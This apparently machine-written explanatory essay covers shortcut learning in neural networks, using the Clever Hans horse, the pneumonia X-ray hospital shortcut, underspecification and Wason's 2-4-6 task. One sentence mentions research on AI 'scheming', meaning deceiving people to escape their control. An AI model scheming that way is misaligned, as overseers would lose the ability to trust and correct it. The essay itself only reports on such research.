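# Shortcut learning and the assumption that a network learned the intended rule

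## Clever Hans, shortcuts and intended rules

Shortcut learning happens when a neural network learns to give the right answers by relying on something its designers never meant it to use. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of numbers called weights. During training, an automatic procedure adjusts the weights until the program's answers on a set of examples are mostly right. The designers choose the examples and mark the right answers, but they do not write down a method for getting from one to the other, and the method the network learns may surprise them.

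*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals. It did well on scans from those hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. The network had learned to recognise which hospital system a scan came from, for example by a metal token visible in the image. Because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, the network could predict it fairly well by recognising the hospital, while learning very little about pneumonia.

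Anyone who examines such a network normally knows what task it was meant to do and has some idea of how a person would do it. That knowledge is useful but can mislead. Psychologists had the same problem with animals more than a century ago, and researchers still call it the Clever Hans effect, after one such case.

### The horse and the commission

Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher in Berlin, spent four years teaching his horse Hans arithmetic with wooden pins, a counting frame and a number chart, much as he might have taught a child. By the summer of 1904, Hans was performing daily in a courtyard, tapping out answers with his right forefoot. When asked to add two fifths and a half, he tapped nine, then ten, for nine tenths. He also spelled words using a numbered table of letters and gave the day of the week for a date. Simple fraud seemed unlikely because von Osten charged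 no admission and Hans also answered other people when von Osten was away.

People had many theories. In *Clever Hans* (1911), his account of how he solved the case, Oskar Pfungst lists a prodigious memory, the sense of smell, signals from a slouch hat, and even N-rays, a radiation that some people then thought the working brain gave off. Most of those who suspected signals thought they were deliberate, and very few thought a questioner might be giving them unknowingly. According to *Levels of communication* (2022), a historical study of the talking-horse experiments, the debate was about whether such horses were a fraud, a new chapter in animal psychology or a case of telepathy.

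In September 1904 thirteen men met to examine the horse. They included a circus manager, the director of the Berlin zoo and Carl Stumpf, head of the Psychological Institute at the city's university. They asked only whether the questioner was intentionally helping Hans. While von Osten put his questions, one man watched his head, another his eyes, others his hands, and the circus manager, who knew most about trained animals, watched him as a whole. Nobody saw a signal. The commission reported that there were no tricks, and that it had also ruled out unintentional signs of any kind then familiar. It did not say that Hans could think, but many readers took it that way because they saw no other explanation once fraud was ruled out.

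The remaining possibility was that the questioner unknowingly gave signals of a kind no trainer had ever used. The commission's wording barely allowed for this. In his introduction to Pfungst's book, Stumpf recalls that he had been thinking of some kind of faint nasal whisper. He could not believe that a horse would see movements too small for the circus manager to notice.

The commission even ran a test that might have suggested Hans could not do arithmetic. In five trials one man gave Hans a number and left. Von Osten, who did not know the number, then came in and asked the horse to do a calculation with it. Hans nearly always tapped the original number instead of the result. The commission could excuse this because in the first two trials the first man had told Hans to repeat the number for von Osten. Its published report counted the series as evidence against trickery, and it had some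 value as such, because Hans had produced a number that von Osten did not know. Hans had still failed at the arithmetic, which the commission had not set out to test.

### What Pfungst varied

Pfungst worked with Stumpf at the institute, and in October 1904 they began a longer investigation, mostly inside a canvas tent in von Osten's courtyard. Pfungst first varied whether the questioner knew the answer. For sums, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the total. They then repeated each sum with the answer known. Pfungst mixed the two kinds of trial so that nobody could blame the failures on a tired or sulky horse. He then used large blinders to vary whether Hans could see the questioner.

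| Task | Condition | Correct answers | Changed condition | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a number on a card | Questioner knew the answer | 98% of 42 | Nobody present knew it | 8% of 49 |
| Finding a named word among placards | Questioner knew its place | 14 of 14 | Questioner did not know it | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two numbers | Questioner knew the sum | 29 of 31 | Nobody present knew it | 3 of 31 |
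| Tapping a number in large blinders | Hans saw the questioner | 89% of 56 | Hans did not see the questioner | 6% of 35 |

An earlier pair of blinders was too small, and Hans, who constantly strained to see the questioner, may have been looking around the edge. Pfungst classed 39 of the 108 trials with this pair as undecided, and Hans was right in 72% of those. Von Osten counted such trials as ones in which the horse could not see. By that count, Hans would have been right a little over half the time without seeing the questioner, and Pfungst remarks that one would then have concluded that the horse needed no visual signs.

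Pfungst found the sign by watching von Osten closely. After asking a question, the questioner leaned forward very slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When the count reached the right number, the questioner's head jerked up very slightly, and Hans stopped. Pfungst later took the horse's part in the laboratory, tapping with his hand while 25 people in turn concentrated on a number. All but two made the same upward movement, which was seldom as large as a millimetre, and hardly any noticed that they were moving.

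Pfungst also deliberately made the movements at the wrong moment. He told Hans to tap 13 but stayed bent forward until he had counted 20, and Hans tapped 20. When he asked for three plus four and did not move until 14, Hans tapped 14. Twenty-six trials of this sort had much the same result. They are perhaps the most convincing part of the investigation. Trials in which the questioner did not know the answer had already shown that Hans needed help from somebody, but these showed that the head movement determined his answer even when the question called for a different one.

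Von Osten was persuaded only briefly. He already had explanations for the failures, such as that Hans was stubborn or lost respect for a questioner who did not know the answer. In four years of teaching, he had also never asked Hans about anything outside the lessons. Pfungst suggests that if von Osten had asked about Chinese coins or the logarithm of 1000, he would have been amazed to find that Hans found new material no harder than old. Such a question would have distinguished a horse that calculated from one that watched the questioner's head.

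Hans got bread and carrots for stopping at the right moment, and he had found a dependable way of doing so. Much of the error people made about him lay in the list of explanations they were ready to test. Ruling out fraud strengthened the case for a thinking horse only to the extent that the list was complete, and it lacked a *rival hypothesis*, another rule that fitted everything anyone had seen. In December 1904 Stumpf published the missing explanation, which required neither a thinking horse nor a dishonest owner.

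Not all researchers have learned the lesson of Clever Hans. Beran (2012), in *Did You Ever Hear the One About the Horse that Could Count?*, complains of having just reviewed another animal study in which the same experimenter set up the choice, watched the animal choose and wrote down the result.

### Four nested sets of rules

Machine-learning researchers use the name of the horse Clever Hans for models that rely on unintended cues, a usage that *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) traces to animal psychology. In the standard example, recounted in *Model Science* (2025), Lapuschkin and colleagues showed in 2019 that an image classifier recognised horses by a copyright tag that appeared in many of the horse photographs.

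Most of the definitions used here come from Geirhos and colleagues. A *decision rule* is the relation between inputs and outputs that a trained network implements, such as which label it would give each possible picture. A *cue* is any property of the input that a decision rule can use, such as an object's shape, the background, or a hospital's mark on an X-ray. Hans's cue was the movement of the questioner's head, although von Osten wanted him to use the question.

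Geirhos and colleagues work through a toy problem in which a network has to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars always sit at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The moons are also smaller than the stars. The possible decision rules form four nested sets.

1. **All decision rules.** Most of these are useless. One of them is to answer "star" whenever the picture contains a white pixel, which fails at once because every picture contains some.
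2. **Rules that fit the training pictures.** Some of these work only because they latch onto peculiarities of those particular pictures, and they break down on new ones. This is overfitting.
3. **Rules that also pass a same-distribution test.** A *same-distribution test* uses new examples drawn in the same way as the training data; the literature calls it an i.i.d. test, for "independent and identically distributed". In practice researchers shuffle the data and hold part of it back. At least three rules for stars and moons pass: go by shape, go by size (by counting white pixels), or go by location.
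4. **The intended rule.** The *intended rule* is the decision rule that the designers wanted the network to learn, in this case to go by shape. It continues to work on a *shifted test*, whose examples differ systematically from the training data. The literature calls this an out-of-distribution or o.o.d. test.

A *shortcut* is an unintended decision rule that works on data like the training data but fails when its cue no longer predicts the right answer. Sorting by size and sorting by location are both shortcuts here. Testing on pictures from the same distribution cannot distinguish either one from sorting by shape, because all three rules give the same answer on every such picture.

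Geirhos and colleagues trained a small standard network on the problem, and it labelled new pictures of the same sort very well. When they broke the link between location and category, its accuracy fell to chance, so it had been sorting by location. A person shown the same training pictures would most likely have sorted by shape and might never have noticed the link with location. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, the usual kind for images, would have avoided this particular shortcut because it applies the same small filters all over the picture.

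### Who decides which rule is the intended one

Nothing in the star and moon pictures marks shape as the proper cue. The designers could have used the same training set for a program that sorts pictures by which corners are occupied, and a network that went by shape would then have been taking a shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues argue that which solution counts as intended depends on the observer, and that a network cannot infer it from the training data. *The Clever Hans Mirage*, a survey of the field by Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), calls a correlation between a non-essential feature and a label spurious because it tends to change when real-world data shift. Whether a correlation will change in this way is a fact about the world outside the training set, so people have to supply it.

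Designers often cannot define the intended rule. For a complicated task such as recognising objects, nobody can write the rule down in full, which is why designers train a network on examples. The intended rule also need not be the one humans use. In medicine, designers may hope that the network will do better than a doctor, and then what a person would do is no guide to the rule they want.

A shifted test detects only shortcuts whose cue it changes. If the sizes of the stars and moons are randomised, a network that counts white pixels will fail, but one that relies on location will perform as before. To catch the second network, the test's designer must think of varying location or vary it by chance. The commission in Berlin had a similar limitation, since its thirteen observers looked carefully for the kind of signal they could imagine.

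### Answers and steps

An investigator can be wrong about a network's decision rule, meaning which inputs get which outputs, or right about the rule but wrong about the steps by which the network computes it. The Berlin public made the first mistake about Hans, and it came to light as soon as somebody asked him a question without knowing the answer. For an example of the second, suppose two networks sort every possible picture by shape and always give the same answers. One might trace outlines while the other compares each picture with stored templates. Because their answers are identical on any test set, an investigator would have to examine their internal computations to find out which network does which.

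Geirhos and colleagues describe a tacit assumption that human-like performance implies a human-like strategy. They explain it using the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between the procedure a system follows and the physical machinery that carries it out. People accept that the machinery of a rat or a network differs from a person's, but they assume that the procedure is similar. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by fine differences in the colour of its walls, even though rats have poor colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint, and once the experimenters controlled for smell, the ability disappeared. The same caution applies to methods that claim to explain networks. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) uses the Clever Hans case to criticise one such method, arguing that a correct output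 doesn't show how the system arrived at it.

Researchers sometimes expect a system to behave badly. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on AI "scheming" (deceiving people to escape their control), warns that researchers who worry about such behaviour may be prone to read too much of it into their results. With most networks, though, the easiest assumption is that the network learned the intended rule. The designers had that rule in mind when they chose the data, and the network's task is usually named after it, as in "object recognition" or "pneumonia detection". How does expecting the intended rule affect what investigators test and what they find?

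## Why a good test score does not show which rule was learned

An investigator's expectations can do harm because an ordinary test can't be relied on to correct them. The usual evidence that a network has learned its task is a high score on test data drawn from the same distribution as the training data. The three rules for stars and moons never disagreed on such a test, so the score could not show which one the network had learned. In most real tasks, the intended rule and a shortcut sometimes disagree, and simple arithmetic shows how much we can infer from a score about which one the network follows.

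### The share of inputs on which two rules disagree

Suppose a network has learned either the intended rule or a particular shortcut. The two rules' test accuracies can differ by at most the share of test inputs on which they give different answers, because on every other input both are right or both are wrong. If they give different answers on one test input in a hundred, learning the shortcut lowers test accuracy by at most one percentage point.

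By Bayes' theorem, the odds in favour of the intended rule over the shortcut after a test result equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that result under the intended rule divided by its probability under the shortcut. Where the two rules agree, the result is equally probable under both, so the ratio is 1. An investigator who starts at nine to one in favour of the intended rule is still at nine to one after ten thousand such inputs. The results are evidence against other rules, such as those that merely memorise the training examples, but not against this shortcut.

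A test can distinguish two rules only if it includes inputs on which they disagree. If they disagree on a fraction *d* of inputs, the chance that *n* randomly drawn inputs include none of these is (1 − *d*)^*n*. When *d* is small, a 95% chance of including at least one requires about 3/*d* inputs.

| Share of disagreements (*d*) | Largest possible gap in accuracy | Random inputs for a 95% chance of one disagreement | Expected disagreements in 10,000 inputs |
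|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 points | 29 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 point | 299 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 points | 2,995 | 10 |
| 0 | none | no number suffices | 0 |

Many test sets have at least ten thousand inputs, so they usually include a few on which the shortcut and the intended rule disagree. Errors on those inputs can still be hard to distinguish from ordinary errors in an average score. Suppose a task has two possible answers and 10,000 test inputs labeled by the intended rule, and a network departs at random from the rule it learned 5% of the time. If it learned the intended rule, it makes about 500 errors and scores 95%. If it learned a shortcut that disagrees with the intended rule on 1% of inputs (*d* = 0.01), it makes about 495 errors on the 9,900 inputs where the rules agree and 95 on the other 100, and scores 94.1%. Someone who sees only the 94.1% can't tell which rule the network learned,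 because they don't know that the intended rule would have given 95%.

On those 100 inputs, however, the network is right 5% of the time instead of 95%. Each one on which it gives the shortcut's answer is nineteen times as probable under the shortcut as under the intended rule, and two of them would take the investigator from nine to one in favour of the intended rule to forty to one against. The evidence is in the test set, but to use it the investigator has to sort the inputs by the shortcut's cue, and therefore has to suspect that cue already. (A tester who does suspect it can also build inputs on which the two cues conflict, which raises *d* to 1.)

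The same problem affects the choice between networks. Developers usually train several versions and keep the one that does best on a validation set split off from the same data. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compares methods for correcting shortcuts when data are scarce and the validation set also contains the unwanted correlation. Delzer and Bender could not reliably choose between versions, even though they knew the shortcut, because too few validation examples broke the correlation. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* (Pathak, Gupta and Jain, 2026) lists such splits among the causes of the problem, since the training and test sets then share a bias.

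### The pneumonia detector and its hospitals

The X-ray network that recognised hospitals is a good example because its makers published the scores for each hospital. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the clinical centre of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They kept scans from Indiana University's hospitals for an outside test. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that the network scores a randomly chosen scan with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen scan without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

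A network trained on scans from Mount Sinai and NIH scored 0.931 on new scans from the two hospitals combined, but 0.805 on Mount Sinai scans alone, 0.733 on NIH scans alone, and 0.815 on scans from Indiana. Pneumonia labels appeared on 34.2% of the Mount Sinai scans and 1.2% of the NIH scans, so many of the comparisons in the combined test set a Mount Sinai scan with pneumonia against an NIH scan without it. A network that can tell the hospitals apart gets those comparisons right without using any evidence from the lungs. Zech and colleagues calculated that ranking the scans by hospital alone would score 0.861.

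Here *d* was not small. A rule that calls every Mount Sinai scan pneumonia and every NIH scan clear contradicts the labels on about 19% of the combined data. The same-distribution test included thousands of scans where the rule and the labels disagree, yet the combined score showed no sign of a problem. The problem appeared only when someone scored each hospital's scans separately.

A network trained to recognise the hospital got only 14 scans wrong out of 30,450 from the two hospitals. The metal token was an especially strong cue, but the network could identify the hospital without it. When the researchers divided each NIH scan into 49 regions, on average 36 of them were each enough to identify the scan's origin with at least 95% confidence. Another network distinguished scans from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from those taken in its emergency department without error. Zech and colleagues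 discovered the likely reason only afterwards, when they looked through the images and found that the emergency department's scanners stored them with inverted colours.

To check that the networks were exploiting the difference between hospitals, the researchers assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the hospitals varied.

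| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC on new scans from the same hospitals | AUC on scans from Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospital carried no information about the disease, the inside and outside scores were nearly the same. As the hospital became more informative, the inside score rose and the outside score fell. Anyone choosing among the five networks by their inside scores would have picked the one that did worst in Indiana.

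The network seems to have learned something about lungs as well as a lot about hospitals, so the view of Geirhos and colleagues that it learned very little about pneumonia is probably too strong. Knowing the hospital does not help in ranking scans that all come from Indiana, yet on those scans the network trained on both hospitals scored 0.815, against 0.725 and 0.756 for networks trained on NIH or Mount Sinai alone. These figures are rough, since only 39 of the Indiana scans showed pneumonia, but they illustrate that a network's rule can be a mixture. Showing that a network uses a shortcut therefore does not show that it uses nothing else.

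### Why training settles on shortcuts

Training reduces a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answers are on the training examples. Those examples are the only information training has about the intended rule, and in some tasks a shortcut fits them better than the rule does. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, mention a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the surgical ink doctors had used to mark suspicious lesions. The ink may reflect things the doctors knew that are not in the picture, so a network that ignored it would have scored lower. The pneumonia detector is a similar case. Better training will not remove such a shortcut as long as the aim is the best score on that data.

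In other tasks the intended rule would score just as well, yet training often produces a different one. Part of the reason is the data. Cows mostly stand on grass, so even when photographs are collected without mistakes, a network can label most photographs of cows by detecting grass. Geirhos and colleagues point out that such networks fail on a cow at the beach. Another reason is that a network trained to separate categories needs only a feature that separates them, even if people wouldn't consider that feature part of what defines the object. For example, standard image networks rely so heavily on texture that they label a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant.

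Which rule a network learns also depends on which rules are easier for it to learn. Besides the data, Geirhos and colleagues trace these differences to the following parts of the set-up.

- **Architecture.** The way the network is wired makes some cues harder to use than others, as with convolutional networks and location.
- **Loss.** The usual loss for classification, cross-entropy, leaves little pressure to learn further cues once a simple one predicts the labels. A modified loss can force a network to use all the available information.
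- **Optimiser.** The standard procedure for adjusting the weights, stochastic gradient descent, favours simple functions. Large adjustments at each step favour simple patterns that many examples share, and small ones make it easier to learn complex patterns.

*The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) gives a similar account for networks trained to judge whether a conclusion follows from a set of premises. Shortcuts typically need only simple computations, and simple computations dominate the adjustments made to a network during standard training. The researchers rebalanced their data so that cues such as the number of words no longer correlated with the answer. This weakened the shortcuts they had measured, but they note that a network might still exploit more complicated combinations of cues. Amazon's hiring tool, another of Geirhos and colleagues' examples,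 had a similar problem. It had learned to prefer men, and removing applicants' names would not have helped because it could infer gender from other clues, such as the name of a women's college.

What counts as simple depends on the network. Most people would find it easier to sort by shape than to recognise an X-ray machine from a patch of grey, but the reverse may well be true for a network. An investigator who looks for shortcuts that seem easy to a person may therefore miss the one the network learned.

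### Equal scores, different behaviour

If several rules fit the data equally well and the set-up does not clearly favour one, chance may determine which one the network learns. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure *underspecified* when it can produce many different networks that score equally well on data from the training distribution. They first illustrate this with a standard model of epidemics, in which β is the rate of transmission and *D* is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/*D*, so case counts can be used to estimate only that difference. A transmission rate of 0.3 with ten infectious days gives the same early curve as a rate of 0.7 with two, since both differences are 0.2, and more early data would not distinguish them. Yet at the epidemic's peak, about 30% of the population is infected in the first case and less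 than 5% in the second.

Researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand categories. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training, such as the starting weights. All scored very close to 75.9% on the ordinary test, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary test was practically useless for predicting its score on the altered pictures.

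They also counted how often two copies gave different answers. Pairs of copies disagreed on 16% of ordinary ImageNet pictures, even though their scores were nearly identical, because they made different mistakes. A low rate of disagreement guarantees similar scores, but the reverse is not true. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings, pairs disagreed on 51% of the pictures.

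These numbers alone do not show that the copies learned different rules that a person could describe, since some of the variation might be unsystematic. The evidence from language networks is clearer. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT, a widely used language network, to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test. But on pairs like "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the words are the same and the second sentence does not follow, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), one group of these networks used syntax, while the others did something close to comparing the words and ignoring their order.

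D'Amour and colleagues found that networks with similar test scores also varied in how much they relied on stereotypes. They trained 100 networks to work out whom a pronoun refers to, and all were right between 96.0% and 96.5% of the time. They then measured how strongly each network linked "she" or "he" to particular professions, and correlated this with the actual share of women in those jobs. The correlation was 0.26 for one network and 0.51 for another. Similarly, the scores of ten networks for detecting diabetic eye disease varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test.

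Auditing a training method once is not enough to justify trusting every network it produces. Even if an investigator correctly shows that one copy uses syntax, another copy with the same training data, design and test score may not.

### Cues that people cannot see

A person could notice the shortcuts described so far, given enough time and suspicion. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) showed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that networks also use cues that people do not see. Researchers already knew that a tiny, practically invisible change to a picture can make a network misclassify it. Ilyas and colleagues proposed that the change alters patterns that help to predict the category in ordinary pictures, whereas many had regarded the misclassification as a malfunction.

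To test this idea, they took training pictures from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and changed each one very slightly until a standard network assigned it to a different category. They then relabelled the picture with that category. To a person, the new labels look wrong, such as "cat" for an obvious dog. They trained a fresh network on these pictures and tested it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

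If the invisible changes were meaningless, the fresh network should have learned nothing useful. When the researchers had chosen the wrong categories at random, it scored 63.3%, compared with about 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. A little visible information might have leaked into the changes and raised that score. In a harder version, the researchers always replaced each category with the same other category, so everything visible in the pictures pointed to a wrong answer and any leak would have lowered the score. That network still scored 43.7%. On a simplified version of ImageNet, the scores were 87.9% with random categories and 64.4% in the harder version.

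Researchers disagree about whether such patterns count as real features of cats and dogs. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), Li, Wang and colleagues tested the patterns with other training methods. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, a network trained with labels on the invisible patterns alone kept about 65% of the accuracy it had with full pictures. Under contrastive learning, in which a network learns without labels by matching altered versions of the same picture, it kept 7%, compared with 78% for visible features. Li and colleagues conclude that the patterns are more like shortcuts that work for one kind of training. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper, reports that people asked to guess a computer's labels for such deceptive images did well above chance on most of them. People may therefore be better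 at detecting these patterns than the CIFAR-10 experiment suggests.

The dispute matters little to someone trying to find out what a network has learned, because the network can use the patterns either way, and an investigator who lists possible cues by looking at the pictures will miss them. Ilyas and colleagues infer that no explanation of a network that relies on such patterns can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network. For example, an explanation in terms of ears and tails may look convincing but omit much of what determined the answer.

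### How much large and varied data helps

A good objection is that many of the best-known shortcuts come from small or narrow data sets. Among billions of varied pictures, some will show cows on beaches, and a network that relies on grass will get them wrong, which raises its training loss. In the earlier arithmetic, this variety raises *d* in the training data, so the shortcut fits less well. Geirhos and colleagues said in 2020 that adding data rarely makes shortcuts disappear, but models have become much larger since then.

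Some newer evidence supports the reply. *From What to How* (2025) examined versions of CLIP, OpenAI's model trained on 400 million captioned images from the web. CLIP was more robust to spurious correlations than simpler classifiers, and larger versions did better. But the paper also found more than 220 failures, including reliance on spurious visual cues and confusion over words with two meanings, such as "crane".

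In the broadest check, *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 public models of this type. They measured ordinary accuracy on ImageNet and *worst-group accuracy*. For the second measure, they grouped the test pictures by both the right answer and the misleading cues, and took each model's accuracy on the group where it did worst. In one test, the models had to identify hair colour in photographs of celebrities, and gender was the misleading cue. In a harder one, they had to tell whether a car was of an urban or a country type, and both the background and a nearby object, such as a traffic light or a cow, were misleading cues. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means that models with more of the property always did better and 0 means no relation.

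| Property of the model | ImageNet accuracy | Worst group, hair colour | Worst group, cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Training on more data went with better results even on the harder test, but using a larger model did not. Data quality mattered too. Models trained on a carefully filtered set of about two billion examples averaged 78.7% in the worst group of cars, compared with 54.1% for an unfiltered set of similar size. These averages cover models of different designs, so filtering may not explain the whole gap, but matched models also did better with larger datasets and with filtered ones.

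Ordinary accuracy remained a poor guide to accuracy in the worst group. Three models with 85.0%, 83.1% and 83.0% on ImageNet scored 73.6%, 86.4% and 31.2%, respectively, in their worst group of cars. The 31.2% does not directly measure reliance on the background, since a model that calls nearly everything "urban" would also do badly in some group. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) notes more generally that a drop in accuracy can have causes other than the background, and that a model can score well without relying on the object. Whatever the cause, someone choosing among the three models by their ImageNet scores would have had no warning of the low score.

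Other recent work suggests that web-scale data has its own regularities. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) found that CLIP's accuracy on a combination of concepts closely correlates with how often those concepts appeared together in its training data. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collected 124 misleading patterns from real photographs and tested 15 large models that answer questions about pictures. The patterns often misled even the best models of the time. Further training on artificial examples improved results on patterns new to the models but somewhat reduced their overall performance.

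A language model can learn the wrong rule from a small set of examples even after training on a vast body of text. Developers add such sets after the initial training to teach particular behaviours. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) examines the side effects in several commercial models, since superseded, and in Tülu 3, whose training data are public. About 250 of Tülu 3's roughly 940,000 examples taught it to reject false claims in questions such as when James Watt invented the airplane. The finished model also rejected the true claim that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. When Murray and colleagues trained versions with fewer of these examples, or with additional questions about true inventions, the fault diminished, which is good evidence that the examples had caused it.

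Such habits can also distort test scores. Murray and colleagues rewrote 1,500 logic questions, without changing their meaning, in a style found in Tülu 3's training examples for extracting data from text. Tülu 3's answers became 70% shorter on average and its accuracy fell by 14%, while another model, Qwen2, did about as well as before.

Large and varied training data mainly removes shortcuts that fail on enough of the training examples. The remaining shortcuts tend to fail rarely on the training data, so they will also fail rarely on a random test set from the same source. Better data may therefore leave fewer shortcuts, but each may be harder to find with an ordinary test. To find them, testers have to choose inputs on which a shortcut and the intended rule give different answers, and which inputs they choose depends on which shortcuts they think of.

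## How expectations choose the hypothesis and the test

An investigator's expectations can supply the first hypothesis about what the network does, and that hypothesis then influences which inputs the investigator tries. Psychologists have studied how people choose tests for decades, mostly with number puzzles, and their results are more mixed than the phrase "confirmation bias" suggests.

### Where the first hypothesis comes from

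People usually describe a network by its task. Researchers built ImageNet to measure "object recognition", so people say a network with a high ImageNet score recognises objects. Geirhos and colleagues think such networks mostly count patches of texture. Deciding whether one sentence follows from another is called "natural language inference", but some networks do well at it by detecting key words. BERT did better than chance on a test of understanding arguments by detecting whether the word "not" appeared. The names describe abilities the designers wanted to measure, but the datasets turned out to be easier than the names suggest.

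Labels have a similar effect. An image classifier produces a number for each category, and its designers attached the word "cow" to one of them. Someone who sees "cow" on the screen naturally takes it to mean what people mean by the word. But Geirhos and colleagues point out that a lookup table could reproduce the labels in a dataset just as well. Hardly anybody would say the table recognised cows.

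The *same strategy assumption* is the belief that human-like performance implies a human-like strategy. It also makes it seem natural that a network that names objects correctly recognizes them by shape, as people do. Geirhos and colleagues, who named the assumption, suggest that it is hard to avoid because people find it very difficult to imagine solving a hard task any way but their own.

Someone who can name the animals in photographs almost certainly looks at the animals, because people have similar eyes and brains and learn the names of animals in similar ways. A network has little in common with a person except the photographs and the labels, so its success is much weaker evidence of how it does the task. Geirhos and colleagues support their diagnosis with examples and don't measure how often researchers assume that a network learned the intended rule, but this assumption would explain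 why researchers are so often surprised by the cues a network uses.

### Wason's three numbers

The best-known experiment on how people test a first guess is from Wason (1960), *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*. Wason told 29 psychology undergraduates that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule. To find the rule, they wrote down other sets of three numbers, with a reason for each choice, and he told them each time whether the set fitted. He asked them to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident. The rule was "three numbers in increasing order".

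Six students were right the first time they announced a rule. Twenty-two were wrong, most often with "increasing by two", and one never announced a rule. To see how the students had tested their ideas, Wason compared each set of numbers with the reasons they had given so far. He counted a set as confirming if it was compatible with those reasons and as disconfirming if it was not.

| First announcement | Students | Average number of sets tried | Average ratio of disconfirming to confirming sets |
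|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 6 | 8.0 | 1.79 |
| Wrong | 22 | 3.68 | 0.24 |

Fifteen of the 22 who were wrong had tried no disconfirming sets. A student who suspected "increasing by two" might try 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24, hear that both sets fitted, and become confident after three or four successes.

Students also tended to keep their first ideas. In 18 of the 22 wrong announcements, the reason the student had given for the first set was all or part of the rule. After hearing that their rule was wrong, students chose a next set that still fitted it in just over half of cases. One student announced that the middle number was the average of the other two. After hearing that this was wrong, the student announced almost the same rule in different words, that neighbouring numbers always differed by the same amount.

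### When a positive test can refute a hypothesis

Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, showed that it is too simple to advise people to spend less time on examples that fit their hypothesis. They call a test *positive* if it uses a case that the hypothesis places in the category, and *negative* if it uses a case that the hypothesis places outside it. Either kind can refute a hypothesis, depending on how the hypothesis relates to the true rule. The table shows what happens to someone who believes that the rule is "increasing by two".

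| True rule | Compared with the hypothesis | Can a positive test refute it? | Can a negative test refute it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing numbers | Broader | No | Yes: 2, 4, 7 fits the rule |
| Three even numbers | Overlapping | Yes: 1, 3, 5 does not fit | Yes: 4, 6, 2 fits |
| Consecutive even numbers | Narrower | Yes: 1, 3, 5 does not fit | No |

Wason had deliberately chosen a rule broader than the ones most people would think of. His rule was only that the numbers increase, which every set that increases by two satisfies, so his students could have gone on with positive tests forever without hearing a "no". If the rule had been "consecutive even numbers", positive tests would have exposed their mistake, and a student who tried only negative tests would never have found it.

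In ordinary life people seldom know which of these situations they are in, but Klayman and Ha argue that they can often make a sensible guess. Suppose a category makes up a share *p* of all cases, and the hypothesis picks out the same share. The hypothesis then wrongly includes as many cases as it wrongly leaves out. The wrongly included cases are among the share *p* that the hypothesis picks out, and the wrongly omitted ones are among the remaining 1 − *p*. A random positive test is therefore (1 − *p*)/*p* times as likely to refute the hypothesis as a random negative one. If the category covers a tenth of all cases, a positive test is nine times as likely to do so, and if it covers a hundredth, 99 times.

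Most things people try to explain, such as a disease, are fairly rare, so positive testing is often a good habit. It failed in Wason's task because the hypothesis, "increasing by two", was much too narrow, covering only a tiny part of the increasing sets.

Which cases to test also depends on which kind of error does more harm. A personnel director who mainly wants to avoid hiring incompetent people should look for failures among the applicants who seemed competent. For a serious contagious disease, it is more important to look for missed infections among people who tested negative. Klayman and Ha recommend choosing the cases most likely to prove the hypothesis wrong, which may be ones that the hypothesis places inside the category.

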